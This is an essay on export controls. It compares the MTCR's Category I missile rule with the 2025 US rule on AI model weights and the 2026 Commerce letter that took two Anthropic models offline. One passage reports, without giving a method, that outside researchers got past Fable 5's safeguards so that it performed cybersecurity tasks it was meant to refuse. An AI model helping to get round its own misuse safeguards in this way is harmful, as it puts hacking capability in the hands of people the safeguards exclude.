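In the first half of the 1990s, Argentina, South Africa and Brazil gave up long-range missile projects, while North Korea, Iran and Pakistan continued theirs. A government that wants a Category I rule for AI models needs to know why export denial helped in some of these countries and not in others. It should also know why the United States, which did more than any other country to create the missile rule, has been relaxing it since 2020.

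### Missile programmes that ended

Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS essay on loosening the regime, thinks the MTCR is outdated, but he credits it with making missile programmes slower and more expensive and with helping to end a few of them. He mentions Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. It is hard to separate the effect of export denial from everything else that was happening to those countries at the time.

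The Condor II is probably the best evidence that the rule worked. Argentina developed this solid-fuel missile with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s, and its designers wanted it to carry about 500 kg for around 1,000 km. The three countries could not make all of it themselves, so they bought technology from a network of companies in West Germany, Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Those companies were subject to the laws of governments that were setting up the MTCR. As these governments tightened their licensing, parts and expertise became harder to get. In 1988 American agents arrested a rocket engineer in California for trying to smuggle missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt left the project soon afterwards.

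Argentina cancelled the missile in 1991 for political reasons. President Carlos Menem wanted good relations with the United States, which had pressed hard for the cancellation. The air force, which ran the project, had lost much of its political power since military rule ended in 1983. The shortage of parts probably kept the engineers from finishing the missile before Menem took office. Without that delay, he might have had to scrap a weapon already in service, which is much harder. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993, according to *The political side of missiles*, a chapter of an online course by Nonproliferation eLearning.

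South Africa got further because Israel, which was outside the regime, helped it build a rocket that could serve as either a space launcher or a ballistic missile. The rocket was first tested in 1989. The MTCR's members were not the main suppliers, so their refusals could not have stopped the work. American pressure had more effect. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, and Israel promised to follow the MTCR Guidelines.

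But President F. W. de Klerk had already decided to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons and was negotiating an end to apartheid. The missile had little military purpose without a nuclear warhead, and the launcher had poor commercial prospects. South Africa dropped the programme in 1993 and joined the MTCR in 1995. Export denial mattered mostly because a government that wanted normal trade in aerospace technology had to give up the rocket first. Members made a similar demand of Brazil before they let it join.

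Iraq is a poor example of the rule's success. Its long-range missiles disappeared because it lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council then barred it from having missiles with a range over 150 km and sent inspectors to destroy them.

Nonproliferation eLearning judges the MTCR "moderately effective", which seems fair. Nobody can say with much confidence how many years it delayed the countries it targeted or how much money it cost them, because nobody knows how fast their engineers would have worked with free access to foreign suppliers. People disagree about how much of the delay to India's cryogenic engine was caused by export denial, even though the dates are unusually clear.

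Delay can matter even if denial never stops a programme by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes ten years to develop and that each year there is a 10% chance that the government cancels it for political reasons. The chance that the programme reaches completion is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If export controls stretch the work to 15 years, the chance falls to 21%. If the government is much more determined, the chance of cancellation might be only 1% a year. The programme would then have a 90% chance of completion if it takes ten years and 86% if it takes 15. The same five-year delay lowers the chance of completion much less, which fits the difference between Argentina and North Korea.

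### Programmes that the rule did not stop

North Korea had Scuds before the MTCR existed. It got a few Soviet-made ones around 1980, reportedly from Egypt, and its engineers had learned to copy them by the mid-1980s. It never joined the regime and had little trade with the West to lose.

The MTCR's ban on exporting missile factories did not stop North Korea, which sold Scuds to Iran and helped it make more. North Korea also supplied Iran and Pakistan with the longer-range Nodong missile. Iran then became an exporter itself. Karako counts Iran's transfers to Yemen, and Iran's and North Korea's transfers to Russia, among the greatest ballistic missile transfers of the past decade.

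Russia is a member of the MTCR. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had both recently served on the US National Security Council, write in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* that Russia circumvented the Guidelines to get Iranian Shahed drones. Strictly speaking, members promise restraint only in what they sell. But it is awkward for the regime when a member becomes the best customer of two countries it was meant to contain.

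The dispute over China's M-11 missile also ended badly. By 1999 American intelligence agencies had publicly concluded that Pakistan had M-11s from China, and the missiles had probably arrived before China promised restraint in 1994. The sanctions did not remove the missiles from Pakistan, but they did have some effect on China's later behaviour. Brockmann and colleagues link a change in China's attitude to American pressure and sanctions over its missile transfers to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria, and in 2004 China formally expressed interest in joining the regime.

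Karako adds that refusals created competitors, since Turkey, South Korea and Israel built up their own drone and missile industries partly because they could not buy American products. China also entered the market and does not attach the end-use conditions that the United States does. He cites Ukraine, which was operating Turkish Bayraktar drones but no American equivalent when Russia invaded in February 2022.

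This example only weakly supports Karako's argument. The Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so a similar American drone would have been outside Category I, and officials could have approved its export after an ordinary review. Israel was making military drones in the 1970s, before anyone had proposed the MTCR. South Korea faced North Korean missiles and would have wanted missiles of its own whatever Washington did. Karako's argument works better for large drones such as the American Reaper, which can carry well over the Category I threshold of 500 kg. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both bought Chinese armed drones after failing to get the American ones they wanted.

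Vaddi and Craft point out that nine countries had nuclear weapons when the MTCR began and that nine have them now. The number is the same because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired some. Little credit for the steady number can go to the missile regime, because treaties, alliances and inspections all had more direct effects on who built a bomb.

### Exceptions among allies

Members have always sold some Category I items to their allies. Britain's Trident missiles are the largest exception, and the United States keeps a good deal of control over them. British submarines draw their missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy and return them to an American base in Georgia for maintenance. Britain makes its own warheads and submarines, but it would struggle to copy or sell a Trident without American officials noticing. Britain had also been a nuclear power for decades,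 so the sale did not add to the number of nuclear powers.

Australia is a harder case because it has no nuclear weapons. Under the 2021 AUKUS security pact with Britain and the United States, it is to receive Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry a 500 kg payload more than 1,000 km. American officials explained to the other MTCR members why they thought this sale and an earlier concession to South Korea complied with the Guidelines. China criticised the Australian deal, but Brockmann and colleagues found no member that had publicly questioned either decision.

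France and Britain caused a quarrel when they sold the Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile, to the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member of the regime. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the two countries said the missile's range was under 300 km, measured at sea level. American officials measured the range at altitude, got more than 400 km and considered the sale a violation.

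Both figures could be right. Air is about 40% thinner at 5,000 metres than at sea level, so a missile that cruises there meets less resistance and can fly further on the same fuel. The two governments had chosen the flight path that gave the figure they needed. In 2002 the members agreed on a standard way to calculate a cruise missile's range, which now assumes the most fuel-efficient flight.

The Emirates kept the missiles. US law allows sanctions over missile exports, and the United States has imposed them on China, but it did not impose them on two NATO allies. A government that set a capability threshold for AI models would do well to settle the test conditions before the first disputed sale, because an exporter with a large contract at stake will prefer the easiest test.

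American officials long applied the rule strictly, even to defensive weapons. Israel's Arrow 3 interceptor destroys incoming missiles, but its booster could in principle carry a payload far enough to put it in Category I. Karako writes that the State Department opposed foreign sales for years before letting Germany buy the system. Interceptors are an expensive means of attack, so applying the rule strictly to them gained little and left an ally without a defence.

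### South Korea's missile limits

The United States had helped South Korea with missile technology, and in return it limited the missiles that South Korea could build. The limit rose in steps:

| Year | Maximum range with a 500 kg payload |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km |
| 2001 | 300 km |
| 2012 | 800 km |
| 2021 | No limit |

Karako dates the second step to 1997. Brockmann and colleagues date it to 2001, when South Korea joined the MTCR, and link it to the terms of South Korea's entry. In 2012 the two governments also raised the payload limit for drones from 500 kg to 2,500 kg and removed the limit on their range. They loosened the restrictions again in 2017 and 2020 before ending them in May 2021.

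These limits came from a bilateral bargain, and the Guidelines do not stop a member from building long-range missiles for itself. American officials could therefore say that the changes had no bearing on what South Korea or anyone else might export. But the limits show how a supplier loses influence over a customer. In 1979 South Korea needed American technology and had to accept American terms. By 2021 it could build long-range missiles without that help, and enforcing the old limit would mostly have annoyed an ally that borders North Korea.

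### Drones and the changes since 2020

In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km per hour. The change covered drones such as the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The United States had first tried to persuade the other members to change the Guidelines. Russia was the main obstacle, Brockmann and colleagues report. So the White House acted alone, invoking "our national discretion" in a statement carried by the news agency BSS.

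The new limit of 800 km per hour was mainly a convenient way to separate drones from cruise missiles, most of which fly faster. Speed had played no part in the founders' choice of the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds, and a Reaper, which flies slower than 800 km per hour, can carry a crude nuclear weapon well beyond 300 km.

The Commerce Department wrote the policy into its regulations in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The policy had less effect than its supporters had hoped. Karako complains that the White House left the detailed guidance to the State Department's nonproliferation offices, and that the new process added delays and conditions.

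President Biden then went further with a memorandum that covered missiles and space launchers as well as drones. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg dates it to 3 January 2025. Defense Daily's *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS* reported that the memorandum is classified, but the White House published a summary. Biden told officials to be more flexible in reviewing some Category I exports to "certain partners with strong export control systems".

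He kept the presumption of denial and the ban on factory exports. Vaddi and Craft say the new guidance sets out when an application can overcome the presumption, so that companies know whether it is worth applying. The public doesn't know which countries qualify. Wilson and Swope infer from the White House summary that Australia and Britain do, and suspect India does too, because the national security adviser announced the policy while visiting there. Karako could not tell whether officials had meaningfully put any of the policy into practice.

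The second Trump administration returned to drones on 15 September 2025, when it decided to review them like crewed fighter aircraft. This freed large drones from the presumption of denial, whatever their speed. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) describes the commercial motive. One American official said the United States would become the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper-type drones.

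The Commerce Department then made two rounds of changes, neither of which affected Category I. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 20 January, eased exports of some civilian drones. Until then, a company usually needed an individual licence to send a drone on the missile list anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. It can now send long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to a wider group of partners under a licence exception, if it meets notification and reporting requirements. The exception excludes any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The department expected the whole rule to save only 30 licence applications a year.

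In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce office that licenses these exports, loosened controls on drones that can stay in the air for less than three hours, up from a previous cutoff of 30 minutes. Steptoe explains that companies can now send most of these short-range drones to most countries without a licence, but that the missile-related controls remain. The Bureau also kept stricter controls on cheap drones that contain certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, because a buyer could easily remove the equipment. The MTCR has a similar rule for removable Category I parts.

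The White House released its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) five days later, on 18 August. According to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), it was the first document with that title since 1995. NAMPA's *US Intends to Simplify Arms Exports to Allies* (2026) quotes the strategy's instruction that agencies look for ways to "strengthen and streamline export control regimes" so that allies can contribute more to collective defence.

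Sputnik's *白宫：美国拟简化对盟国的武器出口* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that the strategy leaves room to further loosen American limits on missile technology for the closest allies, while still trying to keep advanced military technology from adversaries. The White House does see a place for shared restraint between rivals, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, but it does not include missile exports among its examples.

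American space policy has moved in the same direction. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* describes an official shift towards promoting exports of launch technology that the MTCR covers, and calls it part of a trend under both parties.

### The argument over allies

Karako wants officials to presume approval, rather than denial, when a close ally asks to buy or build long-range missiles, and to keep strict controls on exports to rivals. Karako would also keep the Annex as a list of what not to sell to countries of concern, and the understanding that members don't undercut one another's refusals. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, major non-NATO allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. The Heritage Foundation (2026) has similarly proposed a "TRUST bubble" within which the United States and its close allies could trade arms more freely.

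The argument rests on a change in what missiles are for. In the 1980s, a country that wanted a ballistic missile probably wanted nuclear weapons as well. With modern guidance, a missile carrying ordinary explosives can hit a particular building, and many armies want thousands of them. Karako and Vaddi and Craft also argue that refusing missiles to allies, particularly Japan and South Korea, could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, since a country that cannot defend itself with conventional missiles may decide it needs a nuclear bomb.

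Defenders of the rule worry about what other suppliers will do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes criticism that the 2020 change could weaken the regime by giving governments more ways around it. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau report that members of Congress and arms control experts criticised the change, but foreign governments said little. They think the American debate over whether the MTCR unfairly restrains exports could do more long-term harm to the regime than the decisions on South Korea and Australia.

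The defenders' concern is reasonable because the MTCR has no inspectors or penalties, and members comply largely because they expect others to. If the United States can decide by itself that a Reaper belongs in Category II, another member can do the same for a missile it wants to sell. But the Black Shaheen sale came before any of the American changes, so governments didn't need an American example to interpret the rule in their own favour.

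Vaddi and Craft answer several objections to Biden's memorandum. One is that it allows exports to countries outside the regime. They reply that the United States still requires separate agreements to protect its technology, and that the prospect of easier access encourages partners to improve their own controls. Britain and Australia improved theirs to benefit from AUKUS.

Their answer on space launchers is less convincing. Critics say that a launcher programme can become a missile programme. Vaddi and Craft respond that India, Japan and Australia had advancing space programmes in 1987 and now have both launch capabilities and military ballistic missiles, which rather supports the critics' technical point. Vaddi and Craft's argument really depends on all three countries being friendly to the United States, which may not be true of every partner in thirty years.

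Karako's case is strong for a country like Australia, which has good export controls and a long record of keeping American secrets, but weaker for Saudi Arabia, which has no defence treaty with the United States comparable to NATO's and has bought missiles from China. Saudi Arabia was still the first big beneficiary of the September 2025 decision, because that decision depends on the type of weapon, not the buyer. Karako makes much the same criticism and would prefer a policy that considers the recipient first.

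### When denial worked

Karako gives three reasons for the MTCR's early success. The United States and its allies had a clear lead in the technology, so their refusals to export it mattered. They could also focus on one problem, the spread of Scud-type missiles to Soviet client states. And the threat was urgent because of its link to nuclear weapons. In 1987 the Scud was the only widely sold ballistic missile above the Category I threshold, so officials knew fairly well what they were looking for.

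It also helped that missiles were hard to engineer. If the parts had been easy to assemble, a ban on finished missiles would have been only a minor obstacle.

The cases also suggest that a government had to want something that the suppliers could offer or withhold:

| Country | Who would still supply it | What it stood to gain by stopping | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Few companies, after European controls tightened | Better relations with Washington | Cancelled the Condor II in 1991 |
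| South Africa | Israel, until it agreed to follow the Guidelines | An end to its isolation | Dropped its rocket in 1993 |
| Brazil | The black market, for some parts | MTCR membership and easier access to technology | Ended its missile projects but kept its space launcher |
| Pakistan | China and North Korea | Little that outweighed its rivalry with India | Got missiles from both |
| Iran | North Korea | Little, given its hostility to the United States | Makes and exports missiles |
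| North Korea | Reportedly Egypt, for its first Scuds | Very little | Makes and exports missiles |

These are rough judgements about a small number of countries, and the columns overlap because a government with no other supplier is also more likely to bargain. Still, each country that gave up its missiles did so because its government decided it would rather have something else. The shortage of parts made that decision easier but was never the only reason for it.

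All of these conditions weakened with time. Former customers became suppliers, engineers in more countries learned how to build missiles, and accurate conventional missiles gave ordinary armies a reason to want them. Denial was most useful when a refused buyer had almost no other supplier, but the United States kept applying the strict rule to its allies long after many of them could buy elsewhere. Whether the conditions hold for AI depends largely on who else can supply a comparable model.

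## Two American attempts to restrict models, 2025 and 2026

The United States has twice used export law to restrict AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of advanced models on its control list, with a presumption of denial for buyers from most countries, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 it sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, and two models went offline worldwide for 18 days.

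The first measure resembles Category I in several ways. The second resembles it less, because it mostly restricted people who were using models on Anthropic's own computers.

### The entry for model weights

The Biden administration published the first measure, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the American list of dual-use items. The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

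Suppose that an H100 chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second during training, about 40% of its maximum. The work would take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 30,000 of these chips would need a little over three months. The total included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection.

The Bureau called computing "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10^26 operations because government experts expected models trained with that much computing to make dangerous activities significantly easier, and because companies already kept the weights of smaller models all over the world, so controlling those would have achieved nothing. The MTCR's founders reasoned in much the same way when they left crewed aircraft out of the regime.

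The threshold could also rise automatically. A model was exempt if its training took less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model. Exporters could work out for themselves whether a model qualified, or ask the Bureau. Category I has no such adjustment.

Exporting the listed weights to any destination required a licence. The Bureau justified the presumption of denial by arguing that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to all the model's capabilities, and that nobody could easily stop further copying. But it did not restrict hosted access, even to the most advanced models.

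### Allies under the 2025 rule

The rule's treatment of allies is easy to misread because the Federal Register describes it in three ways. One passage in the introduction applies a presumption of denial to "every license application" that involves these weights. Another limits that presumption to destinations outside a list of 19 and sets a presumption of approval for those on it. The regulation itself, which is the only part with legal force, applies the presumption of denial to end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the 19.

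The list consists of the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. It leaves out about half of the MTCR's members, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil.

A buyer's treatment therefore depended on where it had its headquarters. An Indian bank would have faced the presumption of denial even if it wanted the weights only for its London branch.

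Most companies from the listed places would not have had to apply. A licence exception let them receive the weights and store them anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, as long as the site met certain security conditions. An American developer could therefore have put its weights in its own data centre in Singapore, which a literal copy of Category I would make very difficult. The presumption of approval would have mattered mainly to a company whose site did not meet the conditions.

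The conditions were fairly demanding. An outside assessor had to certify the site's security every year, and the operator had to vet its staff and keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed interface there. For a 1 TB model, that applies to any connection faster than:

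8 trillion bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 0.5 million bits per second

Almost any commercial service would exceed that speed, so in practice customers would have reached the model only through such an interface.

The Bureau also exempted the regular, permanent employees of companies from the listed places. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Without the exemption, a laboratory might have needed licences for many of its own researchers.

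### Models trained abroad and the chips to train them

MTCR members try not to undercut one another's export refusals, but in 2025 no group of governments had agreed to control model weights. The Bureau therefore extended American law to foreign models. If a developer trained a qualifying model abroad on advanced chips subject to American jurisdiction, the weights were subject to it too, even if the model was later fine-tuned on other equipment.

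For example, a company in the United Arab Emirates that had trained such a model on NVIDIA chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The Bureau would have presumed denial. The rule let the United States restrict other suppliers without negotiating with them, but only those that needed chips it controlled. American officials might also have struggled to detect transfers between a foreign company and a foreign customer.

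The rule treated chips, which are used to produce models, more flexibly than the MTCR treats missile factories. It required licences for advanced chips everywhere, with a similar exception for companies from the 19 listed places. For most other countries, officials would presume approval until the country reached a limit for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and then deny further applications. Data centre operators that passed a separate vetting process could receive more chips, but they needed permission to train a model above the 4E091 threshold outside the listed places.

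Limiting the number of chips is sensible because a training cluster has other uses. Officials could count the chips without having to decide whether a data centre was an AI factory. The entry for weights did not cover training code or unpublished methods, which are the closest AI counterparts to missile production technology.

### From press release to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration said the rule "stifled American innovation". The law firm Morrison Foerster adds in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that industry and some American allies had also objected to the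 rule.

4E091 stayed on the list because a press release does not remove a regulation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring 4E091. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was a "rule". If it was, the department should have reported it to Congress before acting on it.

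The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. Some accounts date the repeal to May 2025, eighteen months too early. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions the Bureau removed. A few chip provisions survived, but the American control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

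Nobody knows how well the licensing system would have worked, because no company had to use it. Its defenders can point to a numerical threshold, a published review policy and four months' notice. The Bureau expected the whole rule, including the parts on chips, to produce only about 800 extra submissions.

The way the administration introduced the AI Diffusion Rule was a bigger weakness. Seven governments spent years negotiating the MTCR, which gave each of them a reason to keep it. The administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule on its own, invited comments only after publishing it, and left it to a successor that didn't want it. Foreign governments had no role in the rule to defend.

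### The letter to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary system for AI companies to share their most advanced models for review before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had tested the model and approved its release. Anthropic offered a less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a smaller group.

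Researchers at another company then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to carry out cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

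Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the government did not publish its evidence. In an open letter, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view of the danger. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

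Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that this one covered both models and applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter also covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

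Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline.

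On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the 12 June controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks". In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

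### Whether the letter presumed denial

The letter required a licence, but its published passages include no review policy. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria would govern a licence and how long a decision would take (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Their questions suggest that the earlier letter had not made this clear.

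One of the regulations the department cited concerns sales to foreign military intelligence. Any review standard that came with it would be poorly suited to judging an application from, say, a Canadian law firm.

For two weeks the effect was stricter than Category I, since no foreigner could use either model. But the department reopened access by removing the licence requirement, first for some users and then for all. There is no public sign that it ever decided a licence application, so the episode shows how quickly officials can stop a service but not how they would handle licences for one.

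### Is hosted access an export?

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

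Both have problems. The military-intelligence regulation is about particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented, although it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the Act required. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

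A bigger difficulty is that the department has to show that a foreign user of the model receives an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable 5's customers never received its weights. All three opinions were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments against the department. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau explained that foreigners receive technology only when someone reveals it to them, not when they merely could access it. The regulations on deemed exports also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even when engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

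The department might reply that customers can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, but this is laborious, much like recovering source code from object code, and few customers try it. Rozenshtein suggests arguing instead that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export, because the law's definition of technology includes information necessary for developing or using a controlled item.

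That argument is fairly persuasive for blocking dangerous answers, but it does much less to justify blocking someone who wants a cooking recipe. The department would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to separate the two, and that claim depends on evidence it did not publish. Harvard Law Review also points out that the letter restricted the models without saying which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

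Rozenshtein judged the legal basis plausible, whereas the Harvard essay is much more sceptical. They probably differ in part because Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which powers the department had used.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer authority to regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the letter take the bill as evidence that the department lacks this power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

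No court appears to have ruled on whether hosted access is an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the model and its answers were "informational materials" that the law protects. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left little for the judge to rule on.

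The Bureau took a safer legal route in November 2026 to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. It required a licence to export the chips themselves, rather than treating remote use as an export. The requirement applies if the seller knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide such companies with computing equivalent to more than about 760 H100s, and officials decide case by case. Sending the chips abroad is clearly an export, because they are physical goods that cross a border.

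A rule on weights would also have a firm legal basis, because someone who receives the file has received the technology. But it would not have addressed officials' worries about Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had kept the weights and the alleged danger came from what people could do with the hosted model.

### The two measures and Category I

| Clause | Category I | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
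|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Rockets and drones above a range and payload threshold, and their major subsystems | Unpublished weights above a training threshold | Two named models, including hosted access |
| Destinations | All, including fellow members | All, but with a broad exception for companies from 19 places | All, plus foreigners inside the United States |
| Review policy | Strong presumption of denial | Presumption of denial for end users with headquarters elsewhere | None in the published passages |
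| Exceptions | Rare, and only on strict conditions | No licence needed for companies from the 19 places if they store the weights securely | None at first, then a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 |
| Production technology | No exports of factories, and a presumption of denial for the know-how | Limits on chips, but no new control on training methods | Nothing in the published passages |
| Assurances | Binding promises from the buyer's government | Security measures by the company that holds the weights | Commitments by Anthropic before the withdrawal |
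| Other suppliers | Members consult before undercutting a refusal | American law extends to foreign models trained on controlled chips | No equivalent restriction on other developers |

The 2025 rule is much closer to the Category I rule. It had a technical threshold, a worldwide licence requirement and a presumption of denial regardless of the buyer's intended use. It differed most in its exception for allies, a change Karako also wants to make to the missile rule. The Bureau looked first at who was buying and treated companies from trusted countries almost as if they were American.

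The Bureau also required the company that stored the weights to protect them, rather than seeking promises from the buyer's government. Nobody had to promise that a model would serve only one stated purpose, which was realistic because a general-purpose model doesn't have one. As a result, the Bureau was guarding mainly against theft and resale, not against misuse by the company that had legitimately received the weights.

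The 2026 letter has little in common with Category I apart from its worldwide reach. The MTCR lets countries that cannot buy rockets buy launches instead, and the 2025 rule similarly left hosted access open, but the letter closed it. A customer that had accepted hosted access instead of the weights would have lost the service within hours, for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

However, the shutdown strengthens the safety case for hosted access. Anthropic could withdraw both models worldwide in an evening only because it had never handed over the weights. If companies in 18 allied countries had been running their own copies, the department could have ordered them to stop but would have had to trust them all to comply.

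### Acting quickly and acting by published rules

Officials who defend the letter reasonably argue that if a public model could help people carry out serious attacks, waiting months for a new regulation would be reckless. One of them told Politico that the White House had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The 2025 rule alone would not have allowed the government to act, because it let foreigners use hosted models freely.

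The order was poorly suited to the danger, though. Along with any attackers, it cut off cybersecurity teams that were using these models to find and repair flaws. The ban on foreign employees could also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the problem they were supposed to fix. The 2025 rule had dealt with the issue of foreign employees in one sentence.

Critics also say the government treated developers unequally. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but because the government had published no criteria, they had no good way to rebut that suspicion.

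The letter also affected companies that did not receive it. On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its newest models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The government got much of what a licensing rule would have given it without writing such a rule. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the administration had chosen a voluntary review system only ten days before the letter and then bypassed it.

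Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and milder remedies for the ones it finds. The Atlantic Council has a more detailed plan, under which the Commerce Department would publish the abilities that trigger a review, the level of danger that justifies an emergency order, the notice a company gets and how to appeal. A government testing centre would evaluate the model, and the Bureau would restrict it only after a written finding. Congress would see that finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

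The time limit would have made no difference in June, because the order lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to explain why they thought Fable 5 was more dangerous than rival models, and Anthropic would have had something specific to dispute. The Atlantic Council concedes that the restriction might still have happened.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for part of this a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. The company and its critics in government therefore agreed that such a power should exist, but disagreed about the evidence and the procedure.

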